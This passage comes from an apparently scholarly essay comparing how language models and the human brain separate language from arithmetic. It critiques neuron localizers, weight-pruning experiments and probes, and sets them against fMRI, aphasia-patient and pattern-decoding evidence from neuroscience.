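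They also tested the units on stories in which a character has a false belief. Removing the units chosen with arithmetic lowered performance on these stories more than removing units chosen for reasoning about beliefs. The units found by the arithmetic localizer were evidently not specific to arithmetic.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as those with the lowest activity and call the harm from removing them unexpected. But they ranked the units by a signed score,

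*t* = (average activity on hard sums − average activity on easy sums) / standard error

so a unit that ignores the difference between hard and easy sums scores about 0 and lands in the middle of the ranking. The units at the bottom have large negative scores, which means they respond more strongly to easy sums. They may well take part in arithmetic, and a better control group would consist of units with scores near zero.

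The contrast itself has a more serious weakness, similar to that of minimal pairs. Both conditions involve addition and subtraction, so units that do this arithmetic equally in both cancel out, leaving a difference that depends mainly on the size of the numbers. The benchmark tests algebra, geometry and probability, so even a precise map of the units for large numbers might not predict which units would lower the score if switched off.

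### Activity and influence

Jamaa and colleagues and Han and colleagues both compared two conditions, but only Han and colleagues took into account how much each neuron affects the answer. Suppose one neuron's activity differs by 10 between two inputs and its gradient is 0, while another's differs by 0.5 and its gradient is 4. Their attribution scores are 0 and 2, so Han and colleagues would choose the second neuron. A localizer would probably choose the first, unless its activity varied a lot within each condition. Removing the first neuron would do no harm if nothing later in the model used it.

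Another difference is that Han and colleagues disabled neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, whereas the localizer studies set coordinates of the hidden state to zero. A single coordinate has no special meaning, so zeroing 1% of them may slightly damage many unrelated properties. Jamaa and colleagues suggest also examining activity inside the blocks, because reasoning probably relies on more than the blocks' final outputs. Han and colleagues also tested their neurons on tasks very similar to those used to select them, such as two-number and three-number sums, whereas the localizer studies used much more varied benchmarks.

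A localizer's failure to find arithmetic units is therefore weak evidence against separation, and better evidence that contrasting hard and easy sums is a poor way to find such units. To learn how much each difference matters, researchers could apply both selection methods to the same neurons in the same model and test the selected neurons on the same sums.

### Removing weights for mathematics

Another approach removes individual weights, the numbers in a model's matrices, instead of neurons. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, scored each weight in the attention and feed-forward blocks by its size and by how strong its input is:

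score = |weight| × strength of the input to that weight

They calculated this score once for mathematics problems and once for general text, then kept only the weights that were among the top scorers for mathematics but not for general text. For example, suppose the input to a weight of 0.5 has strength 20 on mathematics problems and 2 on general text. The weight scores 10 on mathematics and 1 on general text, so it is a good candidate to keep.

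The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The general text came from RACE, a test of reading comprehension, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, setting the chosen weights to zero almost eliminated the ability to solve GSM8K problems. Accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell by about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the chosen weights made up 1.51% of the model with MMLU as the general text and 1.84% with RACE. They were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

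Because the researchers deliberately spared weights that were important for RACE and MMLU, good scores on those two tests are partly a matter of design. Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Christ and colleagues gave the damaged models three further sets of mathematics problems and five other tasks, including everyday physical reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text. The models failed the mathematics and mostly kept their performance on the rest. (One of the five, on dialogue, showed nothing, because the models were apparently guessing even before the damage.)

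The researchers also multiplied the chosen weights by a small factor, at most 1.1, instead of removing them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, and scores on the other tests hardly changed. Scaling random weights also helped, but inconsistently. For both removal and scaling, they tried several cut-offs for the top-scoring weights and reported the best one for each model, which makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would with a fixed cut-off.

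When Christ and colleagues removed all the top-scoring weights for mathematics without applying the filter, the models lost their other abilities too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the filter reduced the selection from the top 15% of the model's weights to less than 2%, so over four-fifths of the weights that scored highest for mathematics also scored highest for general text. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because both scores depend partly on a weight's size, and a very large weight tends to rank high whatever the input. Even so, most of the weights a model uses for word problems don't seem to be specific to mathematics.

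It's less clear that the remaining weights do arithmetic. Solving a GSM8K problem requires understanding a story, planning the steps and writing them out, as well as calculating. After the removal, Llama 3.2 1B's sample answer to such a problem was incoherent. The removal might therefore have damaged the ability to write long solutions, which RACE and MMLU don't test because they are multiple-choice. But the models also failed one of the further mathematics tests that was multiple-choice, so trouble with writing can't explain everything. The tests didn't include bare sums such as "86 + 15 =", which would show whether the models had lost the ability to calculate or something that only word problems need.

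The experiment also tested only one direction. It shows that damage can remove mathematical ability and spare much of language, but this could be partly because mathematical ability is more fragile. Removing the same number of random weights is a fair control for the amount of damage but not for its location. Christ and colleagues could reverse their procedure by removing the weights that rank highest for general text but not for mathematics. If the model then wrote poor English but still answered 86 + 15 correctly, that would complete the double dissociation.

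## Language and arithmetic in the human brain, and how far the comparison holds

A stroke sometimes destroys a person's grammar but leaves most of their arithmetic intact. Scans of healthy people also suggest that arithmetic happens mostly outside the brain's language areas. These findings led researchers to look for a similar separation in language models. But most of this evidence concerns which brain tissue each ability depends on, while a classifier trained on a model's hidden states tests what information can be decoded from them.

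### Finding a person's language areas

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. It gives one value for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue that typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A single value means little on its own, so researchers compare two tasks and look for voxels that respond more to one than the other.

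A localizer is a short extra scan that uses such a comparison to find a particular brain area in each participant. The usual localizer for language compares sentences with lists of invented words. Participants have to recognise letters in both, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so subtracting one response from the other removes much of the activity common to all reading.

Language areas vary slightly in position from person to person. Averaging several brains before comparing tasks can therefore show an overlap that exists in no individual, because one person's language area can coincide with another's arithmetic area. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher avoided this problem in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011) by locating the language areas in each participant separately. They found that these areas showed little or no response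 to arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control or music. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (Fedorenko, 2014) mentions one exception, a region in the left middle frontal gyrus.

Arithmetic activates a set of frontal and parietal regions called the multiple-demand network. Fedorenko (2013) reports that the same voxels in this network respond to arithmetic, to storing information in working memory and to inhibiting irrelevant information. So arithmetic can be separate from language in the brain without having a region used only for arithmetic.

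Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, contains both language areas and some of these general-purpose regions. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found one set of subregions that responds quite specifically to language, surrounded by another that responds to many kinds of task. Activity reported "in Broca's area" during arithmetic may therefore come from the general-purpose subregions.

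*Situating the left-lateralized language network* describes a network that researchers first identified from brain areas whose activity rises and falls together, not by comparing tasks. This partly answers critics who think the case for a language network relies too much on one method. The network also responded more to meaningful sentences than to sentences of invented words, while neighbouring networks barely responded or became less active. The evidence still comes from fMRI, however. Caplan (2014), in *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"*, focuses on how much fMRI signals can contribute to questions about when people use cognitive control to understand language and whether they need it.

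Activity in a brain area during a task doesn't show that the task depends on that area. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports an example. If the language network responds weakly to arithmetic, that is better evidence that the two are separate than a strong response would be that arithmetic depends on the network. Studying people with damage to the network is a more direct test of either claim.

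### Algebra and advanced mathematics

Simple sums may not need anything like grammar, so they may be too easy a test. *Thought Beyond Language* (Monti, Parsons and Osherson, 2012) used algebra because its expressions, like sentences, have a hierarchical structure. Monti Lab's *Fighting the fight* compares recognising that "The girl kissed the boy" means the same as "The boy was kissed by the girl" with recognising that "5 – 3 = 2" is equivalent to "5 = 3 + 2". Both require seeing that two arrangements of the same elements are equivalent.

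The sentences activated the known language areas. The algebra activated parietal regions on both sides of the brain that earlier research had linked to the size of quantities. Monti and colleagues call this a double dissociation, though their evidence is brain activity rather than lost abilities. Tzourio-Mazoyer and Zago challenged the conclusion, and Monti (2012) replied that they had misread the methods.

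Other attempts to show that the brain processes mathematical expressions as it does sentence grammar have mostly failed. Friedrich and Friederici (2009), in *Mathematical Logic in the Human Brain*, found that processing the syntax of logical formulae involved intraparietal and prefrontal regions, and Broca's area only selectively. *Combination Across Domains* reviews experiments that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A word of the wrong category in a sentence produces a characteristic negative signal towards the front of the head, whereas a misplaced operator in an equation produced one towards the back.

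In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016), Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. Participants heard a statement, thought about it for four seconds, and judged whether it was true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". Other statements were about nature and history.

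The mathematicians did about equally well on mathematical and nonmathematical statements (63% and 65% correct). The control group got 64% right on the nonmathematical statements but only 37% on the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33%. In the mathematicians, thinking about mathematics activated prefrontal, intraparietal and inferior temporal regions on both sides of the brain. These regions hardly overlapped with those activated by the nonmathematical statements.

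Amalric and Dehaene also tested whether difficulty could explain the activity. They compared the mathematical statements that each mathematician found easy with the non-mathematical statements that the same person found difficult, and the same regions were still more active for mathematics. This is some evidence that the activity reflects mathematics rather than general effort, although many of these regions overlap with the multiple-demand network. According to Kisako and colleagues, Amalric and Dehaene's later experiments found that the regions responded to mathematical statements whether participants retrieved the relevant knowledge or computed it.

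The timing of the activity matters for the comparison with word problems. Language areas responded while participants listened to statements, including mathematical ones. The mathematical regions became active after the mathematical statement and stayed active for about 15 seconds. People apparently use language areas to take in a mathematical statement and other areas to think about it.

### Patients who lost grammar and kept arithmetic

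In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. All three had extensive damage to the left side of the brain that had begun at least three years earlier.

The language tests included 100 spoken and 100 written sentences such as "The man killed the lion". For each one, the men had to choose between a picture of the event and one with the roles reversed, so knowing the words wasn't enough. A matching set of subtractions included pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, which also use the same numbers in a different order.

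| Test | Maximum | Guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 66 | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Reversible sentences, spoken | 100 | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Reversible sentences, written | 100 | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical | 40 | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Addition | 20 | – | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 20 | – | 19 | 19 | 19 |
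| Multiplication | 20 | – | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division | 20 | – | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Reversible subtractions | 40 | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums in which brackets change the answer | 64 | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

None of the men did better than chance on the reversible sentences, but they got 35 to 40 of the 40 reversible subtractions right. Someone who ignored the order of the numbers and always subtracted the smaller from the larger would get 20 right. The men evidently understood the role of each number, even though they couldn't tell who did what to whom in the sentences.

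The scores on sums with brackets are less impressive, but few of the errors came from ignoring the brackets. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), for example, ignoring them and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. Only 4 of S.A.'s 19 errors, 1 of S.O.'s 12 and 2 of P.R.'s 21 were of this type.

Varley and colleagues also asked the men to write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still less than 2, and so on. This requires applying the same rule repeatedly, as a speaker does when adding clause after clause to a sentence. On three such problems, S.A. produced 30 acceptable numbers out of 30, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19, although none of the men could build a new clause from phrases.

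The men were also better with digits than with number words. All three understood every number from 0 to 20 when it was written in digits, but S.A. understood only 76% of the spoken number words, and S.O. only 67% of the written ones. S.O. could write the correct number word for 14% of the quantities he saw. If people had to calculate in number words, S.A. and S.O. should have made many more mistakes than they did.

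Varley and colleagues suggest that language and mathematics may have separate mechanisms for handling structure. Alternatively, the two may share a mechanism that is intact in these men but that only mathematical expressions can still reach. This second possibility resembles the problem of damaged input in models that have lost their language units. The patient study doesn't settle which interpretation is right, but it does count against the idea that people must translate an equation into language to work out its structure.

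The results also concern adults who had learned arithmetic decades earlier. A child might need number words or grammar to learn to calculate, and later be able to calculate without them. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, so his scores in particular may be poor evidence about the average person. The study also covers only one direction of the double dissociation, because it includes nobody with intact grammar and severely impaired arithmetic.

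### Evidence that arithmetic draws on language

Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than calculating it, and they may have learned it as a phrase. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the Triple Code Model, in which language contributes to some arithmetic but not all of it. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* describes the model's three codes as one for approximate size, a verbal one for number words and verbally mediated calculation, and a visual one for digits.

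Brain scans by Dehaene and colleagues support a distinction between exact and approximate calculation. According to the review *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a left inferior frontal region and the angular gyri (parietal areas near the temporal lobes) were more active in these scans during exact calculation, while other parietal and frontal areas were more active during approximation. The review also describes a study of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus was most active for problems they reported answering from memory, while a wider frontal and parietal network was active for those they worked out.

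Lin, Imada and Kuhl (2011), in *Mental Addition in Bilinguals*, note that bilinguals do arithmetic more slowly and less accurately in their second language. Language must therefore affect some part of the process, but bilinguals could be slower to read the problem or name the answer rather than slower to calculate.

The three patients complicate the verbal-memory account. Two had extensive damage to the left angular gyrus but multiplied well. The third, S.O., had the most trouble with multiplication even though his left angular gyrus was intact. All three answered familiar multiplication tables faster than unfamiliar ones. S.A., for example, took 115 seconds for 36 problems from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables, and 508 seconds for 36 from the 13, 15 and 18 times tables. He evidently still remembered some of the answers. Varley and colleagues suggest that the patients might have stored such answers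 as visual digits rather than words.

More recent patient research shows that aphasia and trouble with numbers often occur together. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) linked impaired exact numeracy to damage in left frontal and temporal language regions, but only when the analysis didn't adjust for aphasia severity.

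This result fits two explanations. A stroke might damage neighbouring tissue for language and for numbers, so that the link disappears once the researchers adjust for aphasia. Or exact arithmetic might depend on language, in which case the adjustment would remove a real effect. The patients with severe aphasia and good arithmetic favour the first explanation for basic calculation, but three men are too few to show how common that pattern is.

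Number skills vary widely among people with aphasia. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026), four participants did well on most tests of counting and converting numbers between formats, while two with Broca's aphasia were severely impaired. These tests rely heavily on number words, so they may measure access to numbers more than calculation.

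Logopenic primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative condition that affects finding words and repeating sentences, suggests that calculation can suffer for reasons other than language. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) describes a comparison of 14 people with the condition and 28 healthy people. Calculation was the most impaired number skill, and the overall difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for language performance. *Beyond language* (2026) attributes such problems partly to number processes in the parietal lobes, which the illness also affects. People can therefore lose language and arithmetic together without one depending on the other.

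### Structure shared between sentences and equations

Brain areas tend to respond less when some property of the input repeats, an effect called repetition suppression. Researchers can use it to test whether the brain treats two different inputs as alike in some way. In *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, Nakai and Okanoya (2018) showed participants a sentence followed by an arithmetic expression, or the reverse. In some pairs, the sentence and the expression had their elements grouped in the same way.

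Several areas responded more when the structures didn't match, including the opercular part of the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain. On the left, this is the rear part of Broca's area. The brain therefore seems to register some structure that sentences and equations share. This is the best evidence from humans against a complete separation of language and arithmetic.

The location of the effect makes it less of a problem for the language-network account. In a separate comparison by Nakai and Okanoya, the opercular part responded more to arithmetic than to language, while the left triangular part, just in front of it, responded more to language. If the shared effect comes from the general-purpose tissue beside the language areas, both sides can be right, because people would be using the same tissue to handle structure in both domains, but that tissue wouldn't be specific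 to language.

The effect was also significant only under a fairly lenient statistical test, without the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers used for their separate localizer scans. Amalric and Dehaene found a very small overlap between mathematics and sentence processing in nearly the same place, the upper part of left Brodmann area 44. The overlap appeared only in images averaged over participants and wasn't significant in the more precise analyses of individual participants. They say the area deserves further research.

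The meaning of words can also affect how the brain responds to arithmetic. *Give or Take* (2025) compares problems whose objects belong to one category, such as "3 tulips + 5 roses", with problems whose objects don't, such as "3 tulips + 5 vases". The second type produced larger electrical responses of kinds that researchers associate with processing meaning and grammar. This shows that people think about the objects while adding, but they could still do the same calculation in both cases.

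Nakai and Nishimoto (2023) report format-invariant representations of mathematical problems in the brain, meaning that a problem produces related activity whether it is presented in words or symbols. Kisako and colleagues list this work with studies that found interactions between language and arithmetic, but the result seems at least as compatible with separation. If the brain turns both formats into a common mathematical code, the calculation itself needn't involve language areas.

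### Activity in an area and patterns within it

Kisako and colleagues present their study of equations as analogous to observing brain activity in a scanner, and describe their result as "in line with" the human findings. But the usual scan contrast and the linear probe measure different things. The following invented area has four voxels and responds to a sentence and a sum:

| Input | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
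|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The area responds equally strongly to the sentence and the arithmetic problem, so its average activity is the same for both. A linear classifier can still tell them apart by adding the activity of voxels 1 and 3 and subtracting that of voxels 2 and 4, which gives 4 for the sentence and −4 for the problem.

Neuroscientists call this method pattern decoding, and it is the closest counterpart in brain research to a linear probe. It can distinguish the two tasks even within a single brain area that serves both. A linear probe can likewise distinguish them using coordinates of the hidden state that serve both, because every input to a language model produces a value in every coordinate.

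A perfect score is also better evidence of a strong signal in people than in models. Two scans of the same person doing the same task differ because of noise, so a decoder would need a strong signal to make no mistakes. A model given the same input produces essentially the same hidden states every time, so a probe can succeed with a tiny difference that is always there.

| Method in people | What it can show | Nearest method in models | Main difference |
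|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing activity between tasks | Which tissue responds more to one task | Ranking units by their activity on two kinds of input | A voxel combines many neurons, while researchers can read each unit of a model separately |
| Pattern decoding | Whether tasks produce different patterns in the same tissue | Linear probe on hidden states | Scans are noisy |
| Comparing patterns for similarity | Which tasks produce similar patterns | GDV and other distances between hidden states | The GDV summarises two labelled groups in one number |
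| Testing for a code shared by formats | Whether words and symbols produce related activity | Applying a number probe to a new format | The probe can target one number in one hidden state |
| Tracking areas that are active together | Which areas form a network | Grouping neurons that are active together | Brain areas have physical positions, and neighbouring ones are easy to confuse |
| Repetition suppression | Whether two inputs have a property in common | Testing the sentence-parsing circuit on operator order | The brain responds to one input after another, while the circuit test uses separate inputs |
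| Testing patients with brain damage | Which abilities survive the loss of tissue | Ablation | Strokes can't be targeted, and patients may recover or adapt |

Amalric and Dehaene combined contrasts with pattern analysis. They used a calculation task to define parietal and temporal regions, then compared the patterns of activity in them. The patterns for advanced mathematics were more similar to those for simple arithmetic than to those for spoken or written sentences without numbers. The patterns for the four branches of mathematics they tested (algebra, analysis, topology and geometry) also resembled one another more than any of them resembled the patterns for non-mathematical statements.

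This comparison is more informative than classifier accuracy because it tests whether tasks on the same side of a proposed division belong together. Kisako and colleagues could still make this comparison among their own four sets.

Ablation is a better match for patient studies, but it is more precise than a stroke. A stroke destroys whatever tissue depends on the blocked artery, including neighbouring tissue with unrelated functions, whereas researchers can disable exactly the neurons they choose in a model and test the same model again with others disabled. The three patients also had years to adapt, while researchers usually test an ablated model immediately, without further training.

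The patients also had help that a text-only model lacks. They saw the problems in digits, could write down intermediate steps, and received some instructions through gestures, so they could show what they knew without relying on language. The proposed experiment in which a model without language units solves mathematics in images would therefore be closer to the patient study.

Han and colleagues compare models and brains most directly. They based each of their four task domains on a human brain network and assigned arithmetic, logic and computer code to the multiple-demand network. In the models, tasks assigned to the same brain network shared neurons, so the researchers conclude that modular organisation may be a general property of intelligent systems.

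The human side of that comparison is less certain for logic than for arithmetic. A recent study that scanned healthy adults and tested people with severe language impairments suggests that logic, like arithmetic, is separate from language (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*). But an earlier summary of the project by Kean (2024) describes a dissociation between inductive reasoning, which engaged the multiple-demand network, and deductive reasoning. If deduction uses another network in people, models that process deduction and arithmetic with overlapping neurons are less like the brain in that respect.

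People and models also acquire arithmetic in different ways. Infants and untrained monkeys can distinguish quantities, so human mathematics may build on a sense of number that is older than language. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) followed children from preschool into the first years of school. They found that the areas that respond to mathematical sentences were in place before formal schooling, which then refined them. A text-trained language model learns numbers and words from the same stream of tokens, so it must also learn any separation between them from text. Even if the resulting layout resembled the brain's, that wouldn't show that the two had the same cause.

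### Shuffled text and the language localizer

Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that their main test, unlike the usual language localizer, doesn't compare sentences with nonsense, so they added the shuffled English texts. In the plots of Gemma's hidden states, these lay close to intact texts and far from spelled-out equations.

The researchers take this as a sign that their conclusion doesn't depend on whether the language inputs are grammatical. The plots support this, but it also means that the model's "language region" includes the kind of nonsense that a localizer would subtract as a baseline. The region therefore reflects what intact and shuffled texts have in common, rather than the difference between them that a localizer is designed to isolate.

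The difference between the two methods is easy to see in an invented model whose hidden states have only two numbers. The first depends on the type of vocabulary and the second on whether the input forms a meaningful sentence:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact text | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Shuffled text | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Equation | (10, 1) | (10, 3) |

In both models, the two kinds of text are 2 apart and the equation is at least 10 from either, so plots of the two models would look much the same. A localizer that compares intact with shuffled text would select only the second number, because the first is the same for both. In model A, the second number is as low for the equation as for nonsense, which is what Fedorenko and colleagues found in human language areas. In model B, it is as high for the equation as for an intact sentence, so the model's language units respond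 fully to arithmetic.

The shuffled-text check can't distinguish between these models. A closer equivalent of the human experiment would use a localizer to find units that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, then measure how those units respond to equations. AlKhamissi and colleagues have already used such a localizer on language models.

Shuffled text is also a weaker baseline than invented words, because it keeps the original vocabulary and a reader can often guess its topic. Lists of invented words would remove this overlap with ordinary text, but the model's representations of them might be far from those of both text and equations simply because their tokens are unusual.

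The two comparisons seem to measure different things, because the differences appear at different depths. A classifier separates equations from text at the first layer, where vocabulary is probably enough to tell them apart. The representations of intact and shuffled texts diverge only gradually across the layers, perhaps because recognising grammatical order requires more processing. Amalric and Dehaene describe a region in the inferior temporal lobe on each side of the human brain that responds to written numerals but not to similar-looking letters. For digit equations, the separation at the model's first layer might be more like recognising numerals than calculating.

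Some human studies compare language directly with mathematics. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025) used a localizer in which participants judged whether an active and a passive sentence meant the same thing, or whether *X* had the same value in two equations. The researchers defined each participant's language network as the areas that responded more to the sentences than to the equations. The inputs resemble those in the equation study, but this localizer can't be used to test whether language areas don't respond to mathematics, because it selects areas that respond less to mathematics. A classifier trained to separate language from arithmetic has a similar limitation.

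Another localizer provides a human parallel to spelled-out equations. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (2025), participants heard and read short sentences, some of which asked them to do easy calculations. Subtracting the response to ordinary sentences from the response to calculation sentences identified regions more involved in mathematics than in understanding sentences generally. Both kinds of sentence use words, so digits alone can't explain the difference, although the calculation sentences contain more number words.

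### Is the model's separation too fine-grained?

Kisako and colleagues think their models differ from humans in having "too fine-grained modularity", because word problems and fill-in equations formed clusters of their own. They also call some of the geometry cognitively implausible.

In people, the mathematical regions seem to handle several formats. Amalric and Dehaene found that voxels active during simple arithmetic were also active when mathematicians thought about spoken statements and when they looked at numbers or formulas. If a separate region handled each format, the same voxels shouldn't respond to all of them.

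But this compares a coarse measurement in people with a fine one in models. A brain region as a whole can respond to both sums and word problems while the patterns of activity inside it differ, just as the invented four-voxel area responds equally to a sentence and a sum. Finding one region active for every format therefore doesn't show that models divide formats more finely than people do. Researchers would have to try to decode the formats from patterns within the human regions and fail.

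People also have some format-specific processes. The patients were much better with digits than with number words, and the Triple Code Model has separate verbal and visual codes for numbers. Language models use some of the same connections for sums in digits and in words, even though a classifier can separate the two formats perfectly. Both people and models therefore seem to combine format-specific representations with shared processes, and clusters of hidden states don't show whether people or models share more between formats.

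In the mathematicians' scans, activity shifted from language areas to mathematical areas, so Kisako and colleagues reasonably expected the hidden states for word problems to cross to the arithmetic side. But the shift in people took several seconds, while the models had to answer immediately. The tokens of a written-out solution would be a better place to look for a similar shift.

The human brain might also fail the same test. Suppose researchers trained a decoder on whole-brain scans of people reading ordinary sentences and solving digit equations, then applied it to scans of people reading word problems. The language areas would be very active, and the decoder might well label the scans as language even while the participants were calculating. If it did, the models' behaviour on word problems would not be evidence that they are organised differently from people.
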